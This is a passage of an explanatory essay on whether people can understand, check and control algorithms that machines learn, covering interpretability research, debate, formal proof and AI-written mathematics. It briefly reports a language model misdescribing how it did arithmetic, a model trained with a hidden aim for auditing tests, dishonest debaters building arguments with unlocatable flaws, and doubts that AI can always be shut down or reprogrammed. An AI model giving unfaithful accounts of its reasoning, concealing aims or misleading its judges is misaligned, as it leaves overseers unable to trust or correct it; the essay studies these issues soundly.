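In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a very similar network can add numbers by a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. They called the new method the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock.

The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on to identify the sum.

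This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but pairs that came close still caused mistakes. The network compensates by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

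The two networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input counts. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes that easy. When the researchers held the attention constant, the network learned the Pizza, which needs only simpler operations. In that network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, or put the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve.

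So an explanation can be right about one network and wrong about another that does the same job, and researchers have to test it on each one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more general explanation that might cover them all. Research continued with *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which examines how the circles arise during training.

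### Translating small networks automatically

Nanda worked out the addition algorithm largely by hand. Michaud and colleagues wrote a program called MIPS to automate this kind of work. It translates recurrent networks into Python. These networks process a list one item at a time and keep a short record, called the state, of what they have processed.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its results. Next, it records the network's states on many examples and looks for a pattern. When a network added two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters. Two yes-or-no values have four combinations, so MIPS tried every way of matching the clusters to those combinations and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One value was the digit to write down and the other was the digit to carry, which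 showed that the network had learned the column addition taught in schools.

The researchers also formally proved that the translated program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Testing the network could not have shown this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

MIPS translated 32 of the 62 networks. The other 30 had also learned their tasks perfectly, because the researchers had left out any task that their networks couldn't. Many of those 30 networks' tasks are easy for people, such as keeping track of the largest number so far or recognising even numbers. MIPS translated the network for addition modulo 3 but not the ones for modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

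Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table of states. A person could still see the formula in such a table, but MIPS couldn't. Other networks stored information in quantities that varied smoothly, so there were no clusters to find.

For comparison, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo examples of each task and asked it for a program. It solved 30 tasks, including some that MIPS couldn't, and today's models would probably solve more. But a program written from examples may use a different method from the network's, just as the Clock differs from the Pizza, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

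### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Large networks do many things, so researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. They look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits. In one version of the problem, we have a network, a single input and a size limit, and we want a set of neurons within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. It's easy to test any one set, but even 60 neurons can form more than 10¹⁸ sets.

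Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless thousands of other problems also have fast solutions, which computer scientists have failed to find for decades. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and in many versions even a good approximation is hard to find. It can be harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

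However, we can easily answer a less ambitious question by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and we know it needs the neuron we put back. But it may also contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need, and the whole network may still produce the same output without that one neuron by using others outside the circuit.

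These proofs are about the worst case, and training may produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. A person with unlimited time could also test every set. But current methods do have trouble in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit for the same concept. Such a circuit may reflect the choice of examples as much as the network.

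### Tracing one answer at a time

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that respond to recognisable concepts, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which units influenced which others on the way to the answer.

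When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that units for Texas became active first. Together with units for capitals, they led to the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". As with the addition network, they could predict how a change would affect the answer.

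Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. Some units estimated the size of the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a person would. So we can't rely on a language model's description of its own algorithm.

The researchers said their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Even the successful graphs left out much of the calculation. Each graph also describes only one answer to one prompt, so it is more like a record of one run of a program than the program itself.

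### Training networks to be easier to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that graphs like these are readable partly because each unit hides a complicated calculation that nobody fully understands. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, instead trained new networks to be simple throughout. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest networks, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

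The researchers trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another indicates its type. At the end of the text, the network uses attention to find the opening mark and copy its type.

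In another task, the network had to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a high average means two. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network omit a closing bracket, and a test confirmed it. They could also make it add an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

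This is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes before seeing them. When sparse and ordinary networks were equally good at predicting code, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

But sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied three circuits in detail, and each took about a day of one person's work. At that rate, a million circuits would take one person 4,000 years, and the researchers had picked three that looked simple.

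Later work extends this approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary networks.

### Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

Several researchers have argued that the field should stop trying to explain whole networks. In a May 2025 essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that systems this complex rarely reduce to a mechanism simple enough for people to understand. They proposed that researchers start with large-scale patterns in a network instead of its smallest parts.

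Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, came to a similar view. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, recalls him describing large networks as "cursed". In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from full reverse engineering. It would start from practical problems, such as explaining why a model had behaved strangely, and use whatever method worked best, even if most of the network remained unexplained.

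Gao and colleagues still see value in the original aim. They suggest building a series of readable networks, up to one as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If small and large networks use some of the same circuits, researchers would then know what to look for in the best models. As a partial approach, they also propose training a sparse network to imitate a large model only on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

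Both kinds of work continue as of October 2026, with new methods of finding circuits such as the one in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). Nobody appears to have turned a whole language model into a program that people can read.

The move towards practical aims reflects what researchers think they can achieve in the next few years, so it isn't strong evidence about what people could do with unlimited time. It does count against any version of the claim that limits people to the time they actually have. Partial explanations are often enough to answer a particular question, but they don't explain the rest of the network.

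### Could people write a readable replacement?

People might not need to translate a network if they could write a readable program that does the same work. Whether they could do this for a large language model depends on whether intelligence follows from a few general principles.

The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the ideas coming first. The opposing view is that the mind is more like a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) weigh the evidence and lean slightly towards McCarthy's view.

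One of their arguments is that bigger brains tend to be more intelligent, both within and between species. If intelligence were a collection of special tricks, adding more of the same brain tissue shouldn't help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. They add that complex learning evolved separately in animals as different as octopuses, crows and primates, so it can't be too hard to invent. They also point out that a learning program that could eventually predict any computable source of data would fit in 100 lines of Python, although it would need infinite computing power.

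Language models have since given this argument some support, because a fairly simple training program, with enough data and computing power, produces a wide range of abilities. Salamon and colleagues also thought that if intelligence had simple principles, people might be able to design powerful AI that was transparent, but so far only the training program is transparent.

Johannes C. Mayer, who has defended readable AI in online discussions, is more optimistic. His example is quicksort, a common sorting method. Someone reading its code can see that the output will contain exactly the same items as the input. Mayer thinks he could also work out from the code alone, perhaps within an hour, which lists make it slow. He expects that people could analyze a program for general intelligence in the same way. He argues that brains and neural networks somehow learn about the world, so there must be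 instructions for doing it.

Another participant replied that probably fewer than 5% of the many software developers he had interviewed really understood quicksort. Mayer answered that the others probably hadn't tried, which seems reasonable. Mayer's last argument is weaker, because it shows that instructions for intelligence exist but not that people could read them. A trained network is also a list of instructions, and we already know such lists can be unreadable.

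The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more basic difficulty about everyday facts, such as that tires are usually black. If the readable program's source code contains these facts, programmers will have to write down an enormous number of them, and the code will become huge and confusing. The Cyc project has been doing something like this since 1984 and has never come close to what language models can do. If the source code doesn't contain these facts, the program must learn them. The learning part might be short and clear, but so was the training program for GPT-3, and that didn't make the trained model readable.

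Byrnes does think that people could understand the learning part, since human genes build a brain that learns. Kaarel, a writer who goes by one name, doubts that this would help us much. He compares learning how to think to mathematics, which will never be finished, and suggests that however much of it we work out, we will have understood only a tiny part.

Byrnes replied that a good learning program can discover useful ways of thinking, so it doesn't need to contain them all, and it doesn't need to be the best possible program. Nobody found the ideal settings for AlphaZero, but it still played far better than any human. Settings that halved the number of practice games would have saved about half a day.

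Kaarel and Byrnes may both be right, because they are talking about different things. People could understand a program that learns without ever understanding most of what it has learned. Wyeth thinks somebody could write a fairly short program for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He supports this partly with two mathematical theorems.

### Legg's theorem

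In 2006, Shane Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. The predictor guesses each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong.

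The proof uses the same trick as the program Contrary in the halting problem. We take any predictor and build a sequence by always choosing the digit it doesn't guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and after that always guesses the last digit it saw. Our sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so we choose 0, and so on. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

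A program can produce such a sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. So if the predictor is 1,000 bits long, there is a sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits that it will never learn. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be nearly a million bits long. Legg also showed that, above a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove from a given set of axioms that a predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, even when it can.

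The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some limit, including sequences built to defeat them. A short, readable program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program a few lines long could find the shortest block of digits that, when repeated, matches all the digits so far, and predict that the repetition will continue. If a sequence repeats a block of a million random digits, this program will learn it soon after the block starts again.

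In practice, nobody needs a program that can learn everything. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats the others in every possible world, and Salamon and colleagues point out that a method useful for many tasks must rely on some regularity those tasks share. A short learning program can do very well in a world with the right regularities.

Once the short program has learned its sequence, its memory contains a million random digits. As Wyeth predicts, what it has learned is complex even though the program is simple. But anyone can read this memory, because it is just a copy of the block. Neural networks are hard to read mainly because we don't know how their weights store what they have learned, and Legg's theorem doesn't cover that.

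### Blum's speedup theorem

In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For any program that does such a task, there is another that is vastly faster on all but a finite number of inputs. For example, where the first takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the second might take only about 100. A third program is faster than the second, and so on without end.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay sketches how this can happen. Each faster program contains a longer table of facts that slower programs have to compute. Each table is finite, so a program containing it exists, but there may be no way to find the right entries.

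Wyeth sees this as another sign that programs become more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. A designer who always wanted the fastest program would have to keep adding facts to the table, perhaps for no reason a person could give. But Blum constructed his tasks to have this property, and his theorem doesn't show that prediction or translation has it. Byrnes's point about AlphaZero also applies here. If people are satisfied with a program that is good enough, they can stop improving it while they still understand it.

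### Restricting how the system is built

Some people reply to Byrnes that unreadable systems result from how we build them. Engineers who need secure software usually write it with a proof in mind, as with seL4, and avoid code that raises problems like the Collatz conjecture.

The same idea could apply to programs that learn. Designers could require a program to store everything it learns in a format they chose, for example as separate concepts with labelled links between them. People would then know where to find a learned fact, such as that tires are usually black, even though it wasn't in the source code. Even if the program learned a billion concepts, far more than anyone could read, people could still look up the ones they needed.

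This would answer Byrnes's objection if it worked, but nobody has shown that a system like this can match a large language model. The difficulty is that a learning program may use the permitted format in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, a concept labelled "tire" might also carry information about something else if that improved the program's predictions.

The sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained are a practical test of this approach because their connections are restricted. This made them much easier to read but didn't completely prevent this kind of mixing. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other jobs. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks might solve the problem, or that a small amount of mixing might be so useful that training will always produce it.

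## Can tools, teams and AI assistants make up for the limits of one mind?

The limits of one unaided mind may matter less than they seem to. If explaining a circuit takes a day, as with OpenAI's sparse networks, one person would need 4,000 years to explain a million circuits, but a thousand people could finish in four. People who study machine-designed algorithms also have computers, software that checks proofs and, increasingly, AI systems that can do some of the explaining.

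But after four years, each of the thousand people would understand a thousand circuits, and somebody would still have to work out what the million circuits do together. With help, the understanding can end up divided among many people, or nobody may have it at all.

### Dividing a problem among people

Engineering teams already build things that no member fully understands. Someone who designs one part of a processor needs to know only which signals it exchanges with the neighbouring parts. This works because people divided the processor into parts before they built it. Nobody divided up the inside of a trained network, so a team studying one has to find out whether the problem can be divided at all.

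Factored cognition means splitting a problem into pieces small enough for people to solve without seeing the whole. HCH, the endless tree of people, is its idealised form. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried a modest version with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Other people, who hadn't read the review, judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

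| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, with quotations for each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the pieces helped. But the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances rare. With two other ways of combining the judgments, accuracy on the largest arguments fell to 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

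One reviewer called a film's characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Quotations of those words seemed to support a false claim that the film features a group of high-school activists. The clues to the reviewer's meaning were scattered through the review, and no short quotation contained them. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, but no single sentence did. A team would have the same trouble with an algorithm whose behaviour depends a little on everything.

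The reviews were only about a page long, so anyone could have done better than the judges by reading one. An expert who had read the whole review had also already divided up the problem. The experiment tested whether a group can check an account that one person already has, which is easier than working one out. When nobody understands an algorithm, there is no such expert, so the group must find useful pieces itself or get them from a machine.

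### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A machine's argument may be wrong, and it may be too long for anyone to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

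AI assistants can make up for the limits of one mind when the mistakes are easy to find. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

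One example of an argument whose error is hard to locate uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the two primes when the example was written. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. The debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to reliably tell which, an honest opponent would need to be able to factor RSA-2048.

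Suppose an argument has 1,024 basic steps and one is wrong. If the honest debater can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, the judge reaches it after ten choices. If the debater has to guess each time, the chance of reaching it is 1 in 1,024. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the mistake about 90% of the time. An honest debater who can't locate the mistake may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a correct argument.

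Such arguments are fairly easy to make. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assume this claim to support the answer, then support the claim in the same way. After many rounds, someone defending a wrong answer will probably have assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false. An honest AI system could make a similar mistake while explaining a large network in a thousand steps.

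Barnes and Christiano think the trouble comes from a difference in concepts. An expert may have good reasons for confidence that depend on experience and ideas a beginner lacks. An argument for the same conclusion that a beginner can check step by step may be much longer, and the expert never used it and can't vouch for it. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the extreme case, in which the version of a computation that people can judge is too long for the AI to produce. Unlimited time would solve this, because the judge could check every step.

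### Certifying what nobody has read

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, the small part that does the final checking, accepts a step only if it follows the basic rules of logic. People or AI systems can write the proof by any method, because the kernel will reject it if it contains a mistake. People therefore have to trust a few thousand lines of code instead of a million lines of proof.

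They must also confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a program's output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and prints 1, 2, 3, 4 meets this requirement. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A careful reader of the statement could notice the omission without looking at the program or the proof.

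Checking only the statements can save a great deal of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its model Astra in a paper of nearly 250 pages. The technology company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that anyone checking the translation into Lean has just twelve statements to read. They would also need to check the definitions those statements use.

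In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls asking what would follow if P = NP. Computers could then quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check, so finding proofs would be easy too. Most experts think P does not equal NP. If it did, he argued, people could find the smallest possible circuit for a task such as planning the shortest route through many cities, but they would have no idea why it worked.

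Ryan Williams, another computer scientist, replied that people could also find the shortest proofs that the circuit does its job and that other true claims about it hold. The proofs might be incomprehensible, but software could check them. Fortnow concluded that people might not understand how the circuit works but could answer any question about it.

In Williams's world, someone could ask what would happen if they removed a component and get an answer with a proof. They could predict the effect of every change they thought to ask about, which is much of what understanding requires. But they would have to ask about each change separately, with little idea which questions were worth asking. Someone with an explanation, like the person who understands the five-step sorting network, can see what many changes would do without asking.

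Mathematicians now face a milder version of this situation. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician could spend months understanding the proof in the paper, which nobody has certified.

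In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They are in much the same position as Tymoczko's Martians, who trust a genius's reputation, except that the physicists rely on a proof checker.

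### Absorbing 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

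OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November mathematicians were still saying it could take months or years to understand all the material.

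Some of the writing makes this harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

People may still be able to understand ideas that are badly written up, and experts understood some earlier results well. One of Astra's results in August was about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Francesco Fournier-Facio and his colleagues took only days to trace its key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

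In May, another OpenAI model had solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. People understood the proof well enough to take it further, and Will Sawin then found a specific value for a number that the model had left unspecified.

Each of those experts had one result to think about. If a specialist needed three months to absorb each of the 372 sets of results, absorbing all of them would take 93 years of work, which a few hundred mathematicians could share. But OpenAI says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. At those rates, the model could produce results hundreds of times faster than one specialist could absorb them.

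A single proof can also be too long to read in one career. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for prime numbers. The proof is about 250,000 pages long. Reading it at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 50 years. A team could divide up the pages, but anyone who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true would need a much shorter account.

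The mathematician who wrote the commentary argues that his profession has come to value solutions more than understanding. Peter Woit similarly complains in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, though solutions are only a proxy for new understanding. That proxy was reasonable while people had to understand a problem to solve it. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss what to change. They recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice, having experts guide the libraries of formal mathematics, and changing university incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)).

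Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, worries that AI could cause mathematicians to lose direct experience of mathematical understanding (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). If that happens, they might become worse at understanding machine proofs just as those proofs become more common.

### Does the machine teach anyone?

Donald Michie's "ultra-strong" standard for machine learning requires a machine to teach people to perform better, which offers a way to measure whether they have learned from the machine. His "weak" standard requires only that the system improve with more data, and his "strong" standard requires that it also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. A million-line Lean proof is explicit, but it meets the ultra-strong standard only if someone can do better mathematics after studying it.

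The students who read Metagol's rules and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles both took tests of this kind. An AI assistant makes the results harder to interpret, because a person may score higher just by copying its answers. A fairer test would take the assistant away and ask the person about a new change to the algorithm.

Researchers who use AI to explain neural networks have often scored the explanations without testing whether people learn from them. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 received passages with the neuron's activity marked on every word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1, just over 1,000 explanations,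 about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

Explanations written by people also scored poorly. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short description may not exist. Jing Huang and colleagues later examined some of GPT-4's most confident explanations and found that they were often wrong and were little help in predicting the effect of changing the neurons.

An explanation is easier to judge when somebody knows the right answer. Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT wrote a collection of functions, some imitating parts of neural networks, and had AI agents try to describe them by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe nearly half of the functions accurately.

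In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested AI agents on a language model that they had trained to have a hidden aim. An agent working alone identified the aim in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Teamwork therefore seems to help AI agents too, at least when one of them can combine the findings. Today's models would probably do better on all these tests.

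### Who understands the assistant?

If people don't understand an AI assistant, it is unclear why they should trust its explanation of another algorithm. They could ask a second assistant to explain the first, but then they would have to trust the second. The essay *Explaining to humans* raises this difficulty about the work of Been Kim, a Google researcher who builds tools to show which factors influence a neural network's decisions. The essay suggests that such a tool can still expose faulty systems, even if it can't guarantee that a system is reliable.

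An AI assistant might report that a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A doctor can test that claim by covering the label and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, even without knowing how the assistant arrived at it.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) uses this principle from complexity theory to motivate its work on supervising AI. With a formal proof, people need to trust only the proof checker's kernel and their own reading of the statement, not the author.

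An explanation of a trained network is usually harder to check. The doctor's experiment shows that the label matters for the X-rays tested, but other things may also influence the network. A long explanation may also contain a mistake that nobody can find, as in the physics debates, and checking it can take as much work as finding a new explanation.

Fortnow hoped that more powerful AI systems would explain themselves. Google Translate had used male pronouns in an obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós, because the Hungarian original had no gendered pronouns. ChatGPT used female ones, and when he asked why, it answered that Vera is a woman's name. A commenter asked how he knew this was the real explanation, and someone conceded in reply that there was "some circular reasoning" involved.

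Anyone can check that the name is a good reason to use female pronouns, but it is much harder to check whether the name led ChatGPT to use them. Claude's description of carrying the one was also a valid way to add 36 and 59, but Claude had used a different method. Someone who wants to modify an algorithm needs to know how it works, and a plausible justification of its answers can mislead them.

Asking a different AI doesn't necessarily help. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. A reader who can't follow the mathematics then has two conflicting AI answers. To find out which is right, they need either a Lean proof of the correct statement or an expert who can understand the argument.

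## Can people control or change an algorithm they do not understand?

Someone who can't find out how an algorithm works may still be able to limit what it does, change it or copy it. Farmers controlled oxen for thousands of years without knowing how muscles work. But a farmer can see what an ox is doing and has time to react, which isn't always true of someone in charge of a fast and complicated program.

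### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous. He rejected the common belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", which is close to the strong claim. But this might take years or even generations, and the machine could finish its task long before then. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits a wall first.

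One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program at IBM that learned from its games. Such a program scores each possible move by multiplying factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, by weights and adding the results. It then adjusts the weights to fit its record of wins and losses. Suppose the weight is 4 for each piece gained and 1 for each extra available move. Capturing a piece scores 4 and a move that opens up three others scores 3, so the program captures the piece. If learning lowers the first weight to 2, the program chooses the other move. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the person who programmed them.

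The programmer was Arthur Samuel, who replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his answer. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

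Samuel was right that his program only followed rules. He chose the factors and wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, and anyone who applied that procedure to the same games would get the same weights. But he couldn't have listed the final weights in advance. In Samuel's sense, someone who writes a short program to calculate π has put all the digits into the program, even if they know only the first few.

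Wiener's main worry also applies to machines without intentions of their own. He imagined a factory where a machine follows its instructions to make as many bottles as possible. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because the brain no longer receives information about the body's position.

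Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. He called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and he called the fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but people had written nearly all the programs in use by then, so this record provides little evidence about algorithms that machines design.

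### Can we always reprogram an AI?

In 2014, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made an argument like Samuel's in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, published in The Technium. If an AI makes decisions that its creators regret, he wrote, "then we change their algorithms". He considered this an engineering problem and thought it very unlikely that engineers would build an AI that nobody could alter. He also expected people to have decades to make corrections, because AI was improving steadily rather than exponentially. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

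*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Kelly's claim among the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, along with the claim that we can always turn an AI off. Yampolskiy responds to the second claim that nobody can just turn off computer viruses, which he regards as very simple harmful AIs. He says reprogramming an AI in use is equally hard, because it amounts to shutting down the current one.

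People can lose control of an algorithm they understand. Security researchers, for example, often know exactly how a computer virus works but can't stop it because it runs on many computers that belong to other people.

Reprogramming can also be harder than turning something off, because somebody has to know what to change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described an example at the trading firm Knight Capital. In late July 2012, the firm began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending a flood of unwanted orders. While trying to fix this, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then started running the old code too. Knight lost over $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading. Disconnecting all eight servers would have stopped the orders without anyone knowing the cause.

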